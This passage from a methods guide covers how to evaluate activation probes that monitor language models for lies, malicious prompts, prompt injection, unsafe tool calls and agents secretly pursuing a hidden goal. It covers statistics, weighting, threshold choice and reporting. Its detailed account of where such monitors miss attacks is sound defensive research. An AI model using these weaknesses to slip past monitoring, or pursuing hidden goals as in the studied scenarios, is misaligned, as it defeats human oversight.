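Examples can also belong to two kinds of group at once. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests oracles on 20 secret words, with 300 samples per word, and uses the same prompts for every word. Resampling only words would ignore the chance that results would differ with other prompts. The paper therefore also resamples words and prompts together, using every combination of the drawn words and prompts.

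*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studies probes for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and computes its error bars by resampling whole recorded tasks. The test set has 20 tasks, with about 20 positive steps and 200 negative ones. This gives about 4,000 positive-negative pairs, but they are far from independent. One comparison had an AUROC interval of 0.327 to 0.647. Li and colleagues say this fails to rule out guessing but doesn't prove that the probe was guessing, since an AUROC of 0.64 would also fit. They also note that the intervals don't show how much the result would change with another split between training and test tasks, another training run or other attack templates, because the trained probe and the split stay fixed.

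### Resamples with only one class

AUROC is undefined when a resample contains no positives or no negatives. If a concept has 50 examples and two are positive, about 13% of resamples will contain neither positive. Counting these resamples as 0 or 0.5 would add made-up values to the results.

The simplest solution is to draw positives and negatives separately, keeping the original number of each. This suits a test set where the researchers fixed those numbers. If each template produces examples of only one class, they can resample the positive and negative templates separately. Drawing whole clusters avoids the problem if each cluster contains both classes, as in the study by Li and colleagues, where every task has a positive step and several negative ones.

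*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests whether language models recognise attempts at manipulation, omits resamples in which a score is undefined. If the score is undefined in the original data, the paper reports it as undefined rather than as zero. Omitting resamples is reasonable when few are affected, but those that remain all include a positive, so they don't represent the full set. Researchers should report how many they dropped. If they dropped more than a few percent, the counts of positives and negatives are more informative than an interval.

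Resamples with almost no positives can also make standard errors unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items to check an effect on how often models gave harmful answers, which were rare. The p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18, even though 99.5% of resamples showed the same direction of effect, because a few resamples with hardly any variation in the outcome produced unstable standard errors. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result but also reports the 0.18, which lets readers treat the finding more cautiously.

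### The lowest score is too low

Researchers often report a probe's lowest score on any concept to show where it is weak. That score tends to be below the probe's true accuracy on that concept, because a concept is more likely to have the lowest score if its test examples happened to be unusually hard for the probe.

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 65% on each of four concepts, with 50 examples per concept. Each score has a standard error of 6.7 points. The lowest of four independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.03 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest score will average about 58%. This downward bias grows with the number of concepts and shrinks with the number of examples per concept.

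| Concepts, all with a true accuracy of 65% | Expected minimum, 50 examples each | Expected minimum, 200 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 62% |
| 10 | 55% | 60% |
| 20 | 52% | 59% |

The bias is conservative when the question is whether one probe is safe to use, but it makes a probe tested on 20 concepts look worse than an equally good one tested on four. Concepts with the fewest examples are also the most likely to score worst by chance.

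If the true accuracy were 62.5% on each of concepts B to E in the running example, the expected minimum would be 55.5% and the expected maximum 69.5%, close to the observed 54% and 70%.

To get an unbiased score for the weakest concept, a researcher can use half of the examples to identify it and the other half to measure it. With 25 examples in each half, the standard error would be about 10 points, so collecting new examples of that concept is better if possible. Another option is to give each of the five concepts a 99% interval, which makes the chance that all five intervals contain the true scores at least about 95%. E's interval then runs from 36% to 71%, so the probe could be worse than guessing on E or as good as it appears to be on B.

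## Choosing and validating a probe on uneven data

Before testing a probe, researchers usually have to choose its layer, type, training data mix and threshold. They compare the candidates on validation data, which are labelled examples separate from the training and test data. If most of those examples belong to one concept, researchers will probably choose the candidate that does best on that concept.

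### Balance in training and balance in testing

The mix of examples in the training data shapes the probe, whose score also depends on the mix in the test data. The two mixes don't have to match, so a researcher can train on every available example and still weight the test results to match the claim being evaluated.

In logistic regression, the ratio of positives to negatives in training mainly affects the constant b. Suppose the share of positives is p_train in training and p_use in use, and the probe's probabilities are accurate for the training mix. The right scores for use are then:

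corrected score = score + ln(p_use / (1 − p_use)) − ln(p_train / (1 − p_train))

For a probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, the correction to the log-odds at 2% prevalence is −3.9. This lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.02 and a probability of 0.98 to 0.5. Every text gets the same correction, so the ranking and AUROC don't change.

Real probes don't follow this exactly. The weights w also shift with the training mix, especially when there are few positives to learn from.

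### Extra negatives and class weights

When positives are scarce, discarding surplus negatives is a poor way to balance the training data. In the spam tests described earlier, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with either as many negatives as positives or 1,750 negatives. They ran the same comparison on MASK, the benchmark of lies told under pressure, where the larger set had 340 negatives. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC.

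| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

Every test set was balanced, so the differences come from the training data. The linear probes also used class weights, which make the few positives count as much in total as the many negatives, so their improvement is unlikely to come from learning that spam is rare. More likely, they improved because 1,750 ordinary emails represent ordinary email much better than ten do.

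That benefit depends on the kind of negatives added. On text messages, which were absent from training, the extra emails had mixed effects with ten or fewer positives. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059.

A researcher with ten positives can hardly spare any for validation, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings in advance for their main results. They also tried choosing settings by cross-validation on a separate balanced pool, but didn't count its positives towards the one to ten. The cross-validated results therefore assume more labelled data than such a researcher would have.

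Another way to get more positives is to have a language model write them. When Tyagi and Heimersheim doubled the number of spam emails this way, AUROC rose by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as with twice as many real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance declined, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style. For the same reason, such examples are safer in the training data than in a test set, where they could make a probe look better or worse than it is on real spam.

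Class weights alone don't seem to help linear probes much. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, would label a model's reply unsafe. Their probes take as input the angles between a reply's activations and those of 600 reference prompts, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another. Between 2% and 12% of replies were unsafe, depending on the model and the source of the prompts.

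| Prompts | Change in AUROC, same model | Change in AUROC, new model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +0.004 | −0.021 |
| Toxic-chat | −0.002 | −0.009 |

Class weights made almost no difference on the model used for training and made results somewhat worse on other models. They helped attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, but these probes still performed worse than linear probes that averaged over the tokens. Bakker and Louizos suggest that rare positives give an attention probe too little information to learn which tokens matter. Whether to use class weights therefore depends on the type of probe and has to be checked on data like those the probe will be used on.

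### Choosing between types of probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoders work better when training data is difficult, including when classes are imbalanced. An autoencoder finds thousands of features in activations. The researchers picked the 16 or 128 whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those alone. They hoped that features resembling human concepts would make it easier to learn from few or uneven examples.

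They ran the test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page. To study class imbalance, they set the share of positives to 19 different values from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the training and test data. They scored the probes by AUROC, so the changing share of positives in the test data did not distort the comparison.

Their comparison mimics the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC from five standard ones, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and recorded its test AUROC. They then repeated the selection with the autoencoder probes included. Test AUROC, averaged with equal weight on each task, did not improve meaningfully at any of the 19 shares.

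With balanced classes, the autoencoder probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, yet adding them as candidates slightly lowered the average test score. In the harder conditions, they scored best on up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain. A longer list of candidates gives more chances for one to score best on validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues dropped this procedure in two other experiments, one with wrong labels in the training and validation data and one with test texts unlike the training texts. Because the validation data no longer represented the test data, they compared two fixed methods instead. Validation data with the wrong mix of concepts also fail to represent the test data, but this is easier to miss because every label can be correct and every text typical of its concept.

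### How uneven validation data pick the wrong layer

Suppose the probe in the running example reads layer 1 of a model, and the researcher trains a second probe on layer 2. The researcher uses the 1,000 examples as validation data to choose between them.

| Concept | Examples | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 95% | 90% |
| B | 50 | 70% | 80% |
| C | 50 | 66% | 80% |
| D | 50 | 60% | 80% |
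| E | 50 | 54% | 80% |
| Example-weighted average | | 88.5% | 88% |
| Concept-weighted average | | 69% | 82% |

Layer 1 has the higher example-weighted average, but layer 2 has the higher concept-weighted average. Layer 1 gets 40 more answers right on A, and layer 2 gets 35 more right on the other four concepts together. Overall, layer 1 gets five more answers right in 1,000, although it is worse on four of the five kinds of lie.

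The choice of layer for a monitor depends on how common A is when the monitor is in use. If the other four concepts share the remaining cases equally, layer 1 is more accurate only when A makes up more than 78% of cases. A makes up 80% of the test set, barely above that level. A researcher who isn't sure that A will be that common in use should choose layer 2, which is 5 points less accurate than layer 1 if every case is A, but 17.5 points more accurate if A never occurs.

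The 13-point lead on the concept-weighted average is more reliable than the half-point lead. The half-point lead has a standard error of at least 0.8 points, even if the two probes' mistakes overlap as much as possible, so layer 1 might have won by chance. The 13-point lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the mistakes are unrelated, and less if they overlap.

Choosing the layer with the highest average accuracy may not be the best approach if a serious failure on one concept would make the probe unusable. A researcher could instead require a minimum accuracy on every concept, then choose the layer with the highest average among those that meet it. With 50 examples per concept, a layer could pass or fail by chance, so the minimum should allow for several percentage points of error.

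### Weights and balanced accuracy in PRISM

*PRISM* uses probes to find the layer that best predicts whether a model is about to make an unsafe tool call, meaning one that carries out a harmful request. It trains one probe per layer on 35 scenarios and chooses a layer using 16 others. It samples 32 responses to each validation scenario in each of five languages, or 2,560 responses per model.

In both training and validation, the researchers use the weights described earlier, weighting scenarios equally, and languages equally within each scenario. In training, they also use class weights calculated from the training data alone. In validation, they use balanced accuracy instead of class weights, choosing the layer with the highest score, or the lower layer if there is a tie.

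| | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 2 | 318 | 1,715 |
| Safe responses | 2,558 | 2,241 | 826 |
| Accuracy of always giving the majority class | 99.92% | 87.57% | 67.49% |
| Accuracy of the chosen probe | 93.83% | 83.21% | 73.39% |
| Balanced accuracy of the chosen probe | 96.91% | 85.29% | 73.66% |

On Qwen and Ministral, a rule that never flags anything is more accurate than the chosen probe. A researcher who selected by accuracy could therefore choose a layer whose probe misses nearly every unsafe call. Llama's majority class is "unsafe", so the equivalent rule flags everything, and the probe is 6 points more accurate than that rule.

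But balanced accuracy is unreliable when one class has very few examples. Qwen's figures imply that the probe caught both unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 158 safe ones, so nearly 99% of the responses it flagged were safe. The choice of layer depends almost entirely on the two unsafe responses, because missing one would lower balanced accuracy by 25 points, while wrongly flagging another 100 safe responses would lower it by only 2.

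Both unsafe responses came from the same family, a group of related requests. When the researchers resampled the 11 families to calculate intervals, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained no unsafe response, close to the 35% expected by chance. No weighting scheme can correct this, and sampling more responses to the same scenarios would add little. The researchers warn that the layer choice for Qwen is therefore less reliable. For Llama, where both classes are large, correcting some labels after the selection raised balanced accuracy from 73.66% to 74.03% and did not change which layer ranked first.

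They also warn that their intervals don't account for choosing the best of many layers. Suppose 32 layers all had a true concept-weighted accuracy of 69%, with a standard error of 2.7 points as in the running example. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score 74.6% on average. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but the winning validation score is still too high to report as the probe's performance. *PRISM* holds out another 40 scenarios for the final test of its interventions. All versions of a request, including translations, stay in the same data split.

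### Random splits and withheld sources

Keeping related examples together matters most when the data come from many sources. *Latent Undertow* describes probes that use activations from Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Its 168,440 prompts, 32.4% of them malicious, come from 29 public datasets of 25 to 15,000 examples each. The researchers gave the classes equal total weight in training.

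They first split the prompts at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message reached an AUROC of 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 across the five parts. They then used Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out protocol, withholding each of the 29 datasets in turn. The mean AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 across five types of probe.

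One explanation for the gap is that a probe can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both classes. Nine contain only malicious prompts and 13 only benign ones, so in those 22 the dataset determines the label. Given the listed sizes and class shares, always predicting a dataset's majority class would be correct for 93.5% of prompts, and ranking prompts by their dataset's share of malicious examples would give an AUROC of about 0.988.

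This doesn't prove that the probe worked that way, but some results on withheld datasets are hard to explain otherwise. APIGen-MT contains harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. When the researchers withheld it from training, all five types of probe flagged at least 97% of its prompts as malicious. Two of the remaining training datasets, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, consist almost entirely of attacks on models that use tools, so the probes may have learned to associate the tool-use format with attacks. The researchers similarly conclude that the probes learned a mixture of the user's intent and surface features of particular datasets.

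The two AUROC figures are not quite comparable. The 0.998 comes from pooling prompts from all 29 datasets, so it includes easy comparisons between an attack from one dataset and a harmless request from another. The mean on withheld data is based only on comparisons within each of the seven datasets that contain both classes, so some of the drop may come from the change of measure. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because it covers all 168,440 prompts in both cases, and it fell from over 99% to between 77.5% and 82.1%.

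Bakker and Louizos found a smaller gap with just two datasets. Their standard linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.886 on Toxic-chat when trained on it and 0.727 when trained on BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.839 when the probes were trained on Toxic-chat instead. The model stayed the same, so the drops come from the change of training data.

As with the hospital records discussed earlier, a random split is enough if the probe will be used only on prompts from its training sources, but a claim about malicious prompts in general requires testing on sources withheld from training. The standard deviation of 0.0001 shows only that the probe does equally well on any random fifth of these datasets. Across the seven withheld datasets that contain both classes, the linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164.

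Withholding a dataset is a strict test only if the training data doesn't contain the same material. *Latent Undertow* lists the same online repository as the source of two of its benign datasets, one of Python exercises and one of Python instructions. When the researchers withheld one, the other remained in training. All five types of probe scored at least 99% on both. They also scored between 96.5% and 98.2% on a third Python dataset from a different source, so requests for code are probably easy to recognise as harmless even without this overlap. The two datasets should still count as one source when splitting the data and averaging scores.

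### Which probe wins on withheld data

*Latent Undertow* compares five types of probe. One reads only the last token, one averages the last 16 tokens, and the other three read the user's whole message. The first of these three transforms each token with a small neural network and averages the results, the second uses attention to weight the tokens, and the third, called MultiMax, takes the highest values across tokens. The last column below is the plain average of the 29 accuracies the paper reports for individual datasets. The researchers chose not to calculate this average.

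| Probe | Pooled AUROC | Mean AUROC | Accuracy, weighted by examples | Accuracy, equal weight per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.796 | 0.814 | 77.5% | 76.9% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.845 | 0.863 | 80.0% | 78.2% |
| Neural network, averaged | 0.747 | 0.844 | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| Attention | 0.810 | 0.918 | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.839 | 0.879 | 82.1% | 79.6% |

The linear probe on 16 tokens has the highest pooled AUROC, the attention probe has the highest mean AUROC, and MultiMax has the highest example-weighted accuracy. The averaged neural network's AUROC drops from 0.844 to 0.747 when pooled. The pooled scores come from separately trained probes, so pooled AUROC is a poor way to choose between these probe types.

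The researchers reject an equally weighted mean accuracy, writing that sampling noise in the smallest datasets would dominate it and that it has no clear interpretation in terms of a population.

The first reason doesn't hold up. The smallest dataset, a collection of scams, has 25 examples, so the standard error of its accuracy is at most 10 points. Each dataset makes up 1/29 of the mean, so this one adds at most 0.34 points to the mean's standard error. Sampling noise in all 29 datasets together gives the mean a standard error of 0.1 to 0.4 points, depending on the probe. Differences between datasets add much more uncertainty when the mean is used to estimate accuracy on new datasets of a similar kind. Accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across datasets, which gives that estimate a standard error of about 5 points.

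Another check is to leave out the five datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples. The order of all five probes stays the same, with the attention probe first at 79.6% and MultiMax at 77.9%.

Weighting by size makes the estimate for new datasets less precise. Kish's formula, applied to datasets instead of examples, gives the size-weighted average an effective sample size of about 18.5 datasets instead of 29. Its standard error would be about 6 points if accuracy varies as much among large datasets as among small ones.

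The second reason is stronger, because nobody encounters datasets drawn at random from a list, and the equally weighted mean still depends on how someone divided the prompts into datasets. But the example-weighted average doesn't represent a natural population either, because its weights depend largely on size caps. BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, has 15,000 examples, and InjecAgent, which hides them in tool outputs, has 1,020. There is no evidence that a monitor would encounter these attacks in a ratio of about 15 to 1.

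Neither average settles which probe is better. The attention probe leads MultiMax by 1.7 points when datasets count equally, but the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points if the 29 datasets are a sample. The lead depends on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, where MultiMax is 49 and 50 points worse. Without those two datasets, MultiMax would lead by 1.8 points. MultiMax wins when examples count equally because it is 22 points better on BIPIA and on the Enron emails, which are both large datasets. A team worried about attacks on agents that use tools has good reason to prefer the attention probe, regardless of the averages.

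### False alarms and missed attacks in one average

All these accuracies also combine two kinds of error. Accuracy is recall on a dataset of malicious prompts and one minus the false-positive rate on a dataset of benign prompts. Benign-only datasets supply 58% of the examples, so the example-weighted average favors probes with low false-positive rates.

| Probe | Mean recall, 9 malicious-only datasets | Mean false-positive rate, 13 benign-only datasets |
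|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 81.3% | 21.9% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 76.2% | 19.3% |
| Neural network, averaged | 69.3% | 18.5% |
| Attention | 74.9% | 12.0% |
| MultiMax | 71.3% | 11.1% |

Each dataset counts equally in these means. The linear probe on the last token has the lowest example-weighted accuracy of the five, but the highest recall on datasets that contain only attacks. It also raises the most false alarms, so it may simply flag more inputs rather than detect attacks better. A higher threshold would reduce both its recall and its false alarms. Comparing probes properly requires either the same false-positive rate for each or a stated penalty for each kind of error.

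### Choosing a threshold

A threshold chosen on uneven data can be as misleading as a layer chosen that way. In the running example, 400 of the 500 negatives come from concept A. A threshold that allows a 5% false-positive rate allows 25 false alarms. All 25 could come from the 100 negatives of the other four concepts, so the false-positive rate would be 25% across those four and zero for A. Checking each concept separately would reveal this, but the four smaller concepts have only 25 negatives each, so a 5% limit allows just one false alarm per concept.

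*Latent Undertow* used a threshold of 0.5 for every withheld dataset. Its reasons were that a team using a probe in a new setting may have no labelled examples from it, and that choosing a threshold for each dataset would test the probe and the adjustment together. At 0.5, the linear probe on the last token flagged 0.5% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca, 25.5% of the Enron emails and 92.7% of the harmless tool requests in xLAM.

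They also measured recall on each withheld dataset after resetting the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on that dataset. They could do this only for the seven datasets with both classes. The linear probe's mean recall was 38.9%, compared with 97.4% under random splits. The earlier calculation gave this probe a precision of 0.67 at 2% prevalence. With a recall of 38.9%, its precision would be 0.44, and it would miss most attacks.

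Even 38.9% is an average of very different results. Recall was 93.5% on one general collection of injection attempts, 14.4% on another and 2.4% on BIPIA. It was 0.5% on AgentDojo, but that dataset has only about 50 benign examples, so a 1% false-positive rate is half an example. Resetting the threshold also requires labelled benign prompts from the new source, so the mean is more optimistic than it appears from the 1% false-positive rate.

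Testing a rule for setting the threshold gives a more realistic result than testing a fixed threshold. The rule might set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the benign prompts in some validation data. The researcher withholds each source in turn, applies the rule to the remaining sources, and records the false-positive rate on the withheld one. If the rate is 1% on familiar sources and 20% on new ones, the researcher knows roughly how many extra false alarms to expect from new sources.

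### Selection without using the test source

Leave-one-dataset-out tests can also mislead if researchers use the results to choose a layer or type of probe. If a researcher tries 32 layers, picks the one with the best average over the withheld datasets and reports that average, the score is too high for the reason given above. All the datasets influenced the choice of layer, even though each was left out of training for the probe tested on it.

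Fomin avoided much of this problem by using a default layer. According to *Latent Undertow*, he compared five layers of Llama-3.1-8B at two token positions on withheld datasets. Layers 27 and 31 both reached about 82% example-weighted accuracy, and no layer was best on every dataset. He chose layer 31 because it is the final layer and did not claim it was the best. The later study used the same default.

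Bakker and Louizos improved probes trained on one model and used on another by choosing the depth and the training model with validation data. Their baseline read activations at a fixed depth, 80% of the way through each model. Choosing with validation data from models other than the test model raised AUROC from 0.851 to 0.864 on BeaverTails and from 0.804 to 0.820 on Toxic-chat. Combining all the layers instead of choosing one did equally well on BeaverTails and slightly better on Toxic-chat, with an AUROC of 0.836.

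When the choice does matter, a researcher can withhold sources at two levels. With 29 sources, the procedure is:

1. Withhold one source for testing.
2. Withhold each of the other 28 in turn, train every candidate on the remaining 27, and score it on the source withheld in this step.
3. Average each candidate's 28 scores, using the target weights, and choose the best candidate.
4. Train that candidate on all 28 sources and test it once on the source from step 1.
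5. Repeat for every source, and average the 29 test results with the same weights.

The test source then has no influence on the choice. A probe trained without two particular sources can be used in two rounds, so each candidate needs 406 fits for step 2, plus at most 29 for step 4. This is practical for linear probes once the researcher has stored the activations, since the language model doesn't have to run again.

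The result estimates how well the whole selection procedure works on a new source. If the selected candidate often changes between rounds, the data are too weak to identify the best one. The researcher might then prefer a simple default or collect examples from more sources.

Two-level withholding is difficult with few concepts. In the running example, each choice would depend on four concepts, and one of them could easily decide it. Withholding concept A from training would also remove 80% of the data, so the resulting probe could be much weaker than the one the researcher plans to use. Reducing A's share before training would make the rounds more alike, but the probe being tested would then be trained on less data.

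## What a probe report should state

Readers can't see the weights, thresholds and withheld sources behind a score unless the researcher writes them down. For the running example, everything a reader needs fits on one page.

### A model report

Suppose the probe's training data covered concepts A, B and C but not D or E. A's 800 test examples come from the eight templates described earlier, and the researcher wrote the other 200 test examples individually. The report starts with the contents of the test set and the accuracy on each concept.

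| Concept | Lies | Honest replies | Independent sources | In training | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 8 templates | Yes | 95% | 87% to 100% |
| B | 25 | 25 | 50 | Yes | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| C | 25 | 25 | 50 | Yes | 66% | 52% to 78% |
| D | 25 | 25 | 50 | No | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| E | 25 | 25 | 50 | No | 54% | 40% to 67% |

(The interval for A treats the eight templates as a small sample. The others are Wilson intervals.)

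The next table separates the two kinds of error and adds a baseline, a classifier that sees only the length of the reply.

| Concept | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 4% | 81% |
| B | 64% | 24% | 52% |
| C | 60% | 28% | 56% |
| D | 52% | 32% | 50% |
| E | 44% | 36% | 50% |
| Concept-weighted | 62.8% | 24.8% | 57.8% |
| Example-weighted | 86.2% | 9.2% | 75.2% |

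The remaining entries are short.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline score | Concept-weighted accuracy, 69% |
| Target weights | One fifth per concept, because nobody knows how common each kind of lie is in use |
| Interval for the headline | 63% to 75% for these five kinds, 49% to 89% for kinds of lie in general |
| Example-weighted accuracy | 88.5% (82% to 95%), for data with the test set's mix |
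| Always answering "honest" | 50% on every concept |
| Concepts withheld from training | D and E, 57% together (47% to 66%) |
| Prevalence | 50% in the test, 2% assumed in use |
| Precision at 2% | 5%, if lies and honest replies are both spread evenly over the five kinds |
| Threshold | 0.5, fixed before the test |

The probe beats the length baseline by 14 points on A and by 18 on B, so A's high score may partly reflect templates that make lies and honest replies differ in length. The precision entry depends heavily on the weights, and would be three times as high, at 16%, with the example-weighted error rates.

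### Wording that fits each result

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Example-weighted accuracy | "88.5% on data that are 80% concept A and half lies" | "88.5% accurate at detecting these concepts" |
| Accuracy on each concept | "95% on A, 54% to 70% on four others with 50 examples each" | "Detects five kinds of lie" |
| Concept-weighted accuracy | "Averages 69% over the five kinds tested" | "Detects 69% of lies" |
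| Accuracy on D and E | "57% on two kinds absent from training, which doesn't rule out guessing" | "Generalises to new kinds of lie" |
| Precision at 2% | "About one alarm in 20 would be correct, if all five kinds are equally common" | "Ready for use as a monitor" |

"88.5% accurate at detecting these concepts" is misleading because readers will assume the probe is about that accurate on each concept. The figure is 6.5 points too low for A and at least 18.5 points too high for the other four. The longer wording in the second row shows where the probe works and how little data there is for the weaker results.

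The choice of measure also limits what a report can claim. Moustafa and colleagues rely mainly on AUROC because they want to know how a model's activations represent different lies, and they leave performance under strict false-positive limits to future work. Their results support claims about ranking, but not about how many lies a monitor would catch.

### When a claim of general skill is justified

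The claim "this probe detects lying" covers kinds of lie that nobody tested, so the evidence for it has to come from concepts withheld from training. The probe should clearly beat the baseline on those concepts, using a threshold chosen without them, and the uncertainty interval should account for the concepts being only a sample. The researcher should also have drawn the concepts from a list written in advance.

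The number of withheld concepts limits how strong the claim can be. If a probe reaches the required accuracy on all ten concepts drawn at random from a long list, it could still, at 95% confidence, fall short on up to 26% of the list, because a probe with that failure rate would pass all ten tests 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 passes out of 59. Estimating an average to within ±5 points would also take about 40 concepts, given the spread in the running example.

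Tests of deception probes cover perhaps four or ten kinds of lie, which falls well short of that. One clear failure also refutes the general claim, however high the probe's average score. The probe that ranked knowledge denials the wrong way round doesn't "detect lying", even though it did well on the convincing game. In most cases the researcher should name the kinds of lie tested and limit the claim to them.

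### Published advice

Abbasi and colleagues end their study of hijacked-agent detectors with seven recommendations. In short, they ask evaluators to:

1. Report AUROC alongside prevalence-weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated prevalences.
2. State the mix of negatives, with a false-positive rate for each class of negative and recall for each pattern of attack.
3. Report what share of the test's tool calls use tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools.
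4. Fix thresholds without test data and show how they perform on every test set.
5. Include a simple baseline that reads the text, and vary cues that an attacker controls, such as length.
6. Accompany any claim about transfer to a new benchmark with a test of the same detector trained on that benchmark.
7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way.

Some safety researchers offer simpler advice, borrowed from work on privacy attacks. They recommend reporting recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting recall against false-positive rate on logarithmic axes so that the low rates are visible. In privacy research, an attack that confidently exposes one person in 1,000 is a serious threat even if it only guesses about everyone else.

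Under both sets of advice, AUROC is insufficient, and a report should also give results at thresholds that people might use. For example, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), two probes for one behaviour have AUROCs that look similar, 0.962 and 0.993, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 40% and 86%.

Neither set explains how to combine concepts of unequal size. The second recommendation by Abbasi and colleagues, to report recall for each attack pattern, comes closest because it would reveal concepts the probe detects poorly. But they don't recommend reporting the number of examples or independent sources behind each figure, or give a rule for averaging the patterns. They went further in their own analysis. One model, GPT-4o, produced 81.3% of the successful attacks in their AgentDojo data, so they also analysed a version reweighted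 to match the mix of models in the benign runs.

Advice about very low false-positive rates also conflicts with reporting each concept separately. A test needs at least 1,000 negatives for one false alarm to mean a rate of 0.1% or less. The running example has 500 in total, and only 25 for each small concept. Omitting a result is better than reporting one that depends on a single text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives AUROC and its interval for every evaluation set, but prints "n/a" for recall at a 1% false-positive rate when a set has fewer than 100 negatives.

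### How published reports combine their test sets

Kramár and colleagues compare the Gemini probes using a single "test error", calculated from error rates on nine datasets. They report all nine rates for every classifier, so readers can combine them differently. The table recombines the rates for the five attack datasets, using the paper's test counts.

| Attack dataset | Listed examples | Missed by selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
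|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 918 | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 1,718 | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 320 | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 17,108 | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red teaming | 431 | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Equal weight per dataset | | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Equal weight per example | 20,495 | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The probe misses fewer than half as many attacks as the language model when every example counts equally, but it misses more than the language model when every dataset counts equally. Known jailbreaks make up 83% of the examples. Kramár and colleagues made them by applying a list of tricks to the short prompts, which works out to about 19 versions of each prompt. Counting every example equally therefore mostly measures how the two classifiers handle variations of the same requests.

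The published test errors seem to avoid this problem. They match the result of averaging the datasets within each type of error, then weighting the three types 50, 2 and 5. For Flash this gives 2.04%, the published figure. The formula in the paper, read literally, weights every dataset separately, which would give 3.14% for Flash and drop Gemini 2.5 Pro from second place to fourth. Readers can discover this only because the paper prints the individual rates.

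Readers can't recover good confidence intervals. The list of test counts omits the two sets of hard negatives. It lists 1,718 attacks for long prompts, but the paper also says that removing overlap with the training data left 436 in all. Nearly all the published rates for that dataset are multiples of 1/231, so the actual test was probably much smaller than the listed count.

The error bars on the overall score also mean different things for different classifiers. For probes, they show how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and chose the best. For Flash, they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples. Kramár and colleagues explain this clearly, but a reader comparing the bars on a chart could easily miss it. Neither kind shows how well a classifier would do on new kinds of attack.

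*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 98.7% for probes that monitor AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal. The figure covers 700 runs in 14 scenarios. The main text doesn't specify whether it is a single AUROC for the pooled steps of all scenarios or an average of 14 separate AUROCs. Pooling would give more weight to scenarios with longer runs and would include comparisons between steps from different scenarios. Without a result for each scenario, a reader can't tell whether the probes fail on one of them.

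Hollinsworth and colleagues disclose two other choices that affect what readers can infer. They compute the intervals by resampling runs, so the intervals describe the uncertainty for new runs of the same scenarios. They also set the recall thresholds on the test data itself, at the level that 1% of the harmless steps exceed. The false-positive rate is therefore 1% by construction, and the result can't show how many false alarms the same threshold would raise on other data.

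Readers can work out more for themselves from other published results. Natarajan and colleagues list the honest and dishonest replies in each of their ten sets, so readers can see which sets would count most in an average weighted by number of examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports the mean AUROC across its test datasets as the main result and gives the individual results in an appendix.

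### Why one number isn't enough

People choosing between probes need a single number, and the model report has one. But two headline scores are comparable only if they use the same concepts and weights. Suppose a second report gives a concept-weighted accuracy of 80% for a probe tested only on A and B. That probe looks much better than the first, which scored 69%, but the first probe averages 82.5% on the same two concepts. Readers can work this out only if the first report gives separate results for each concept.

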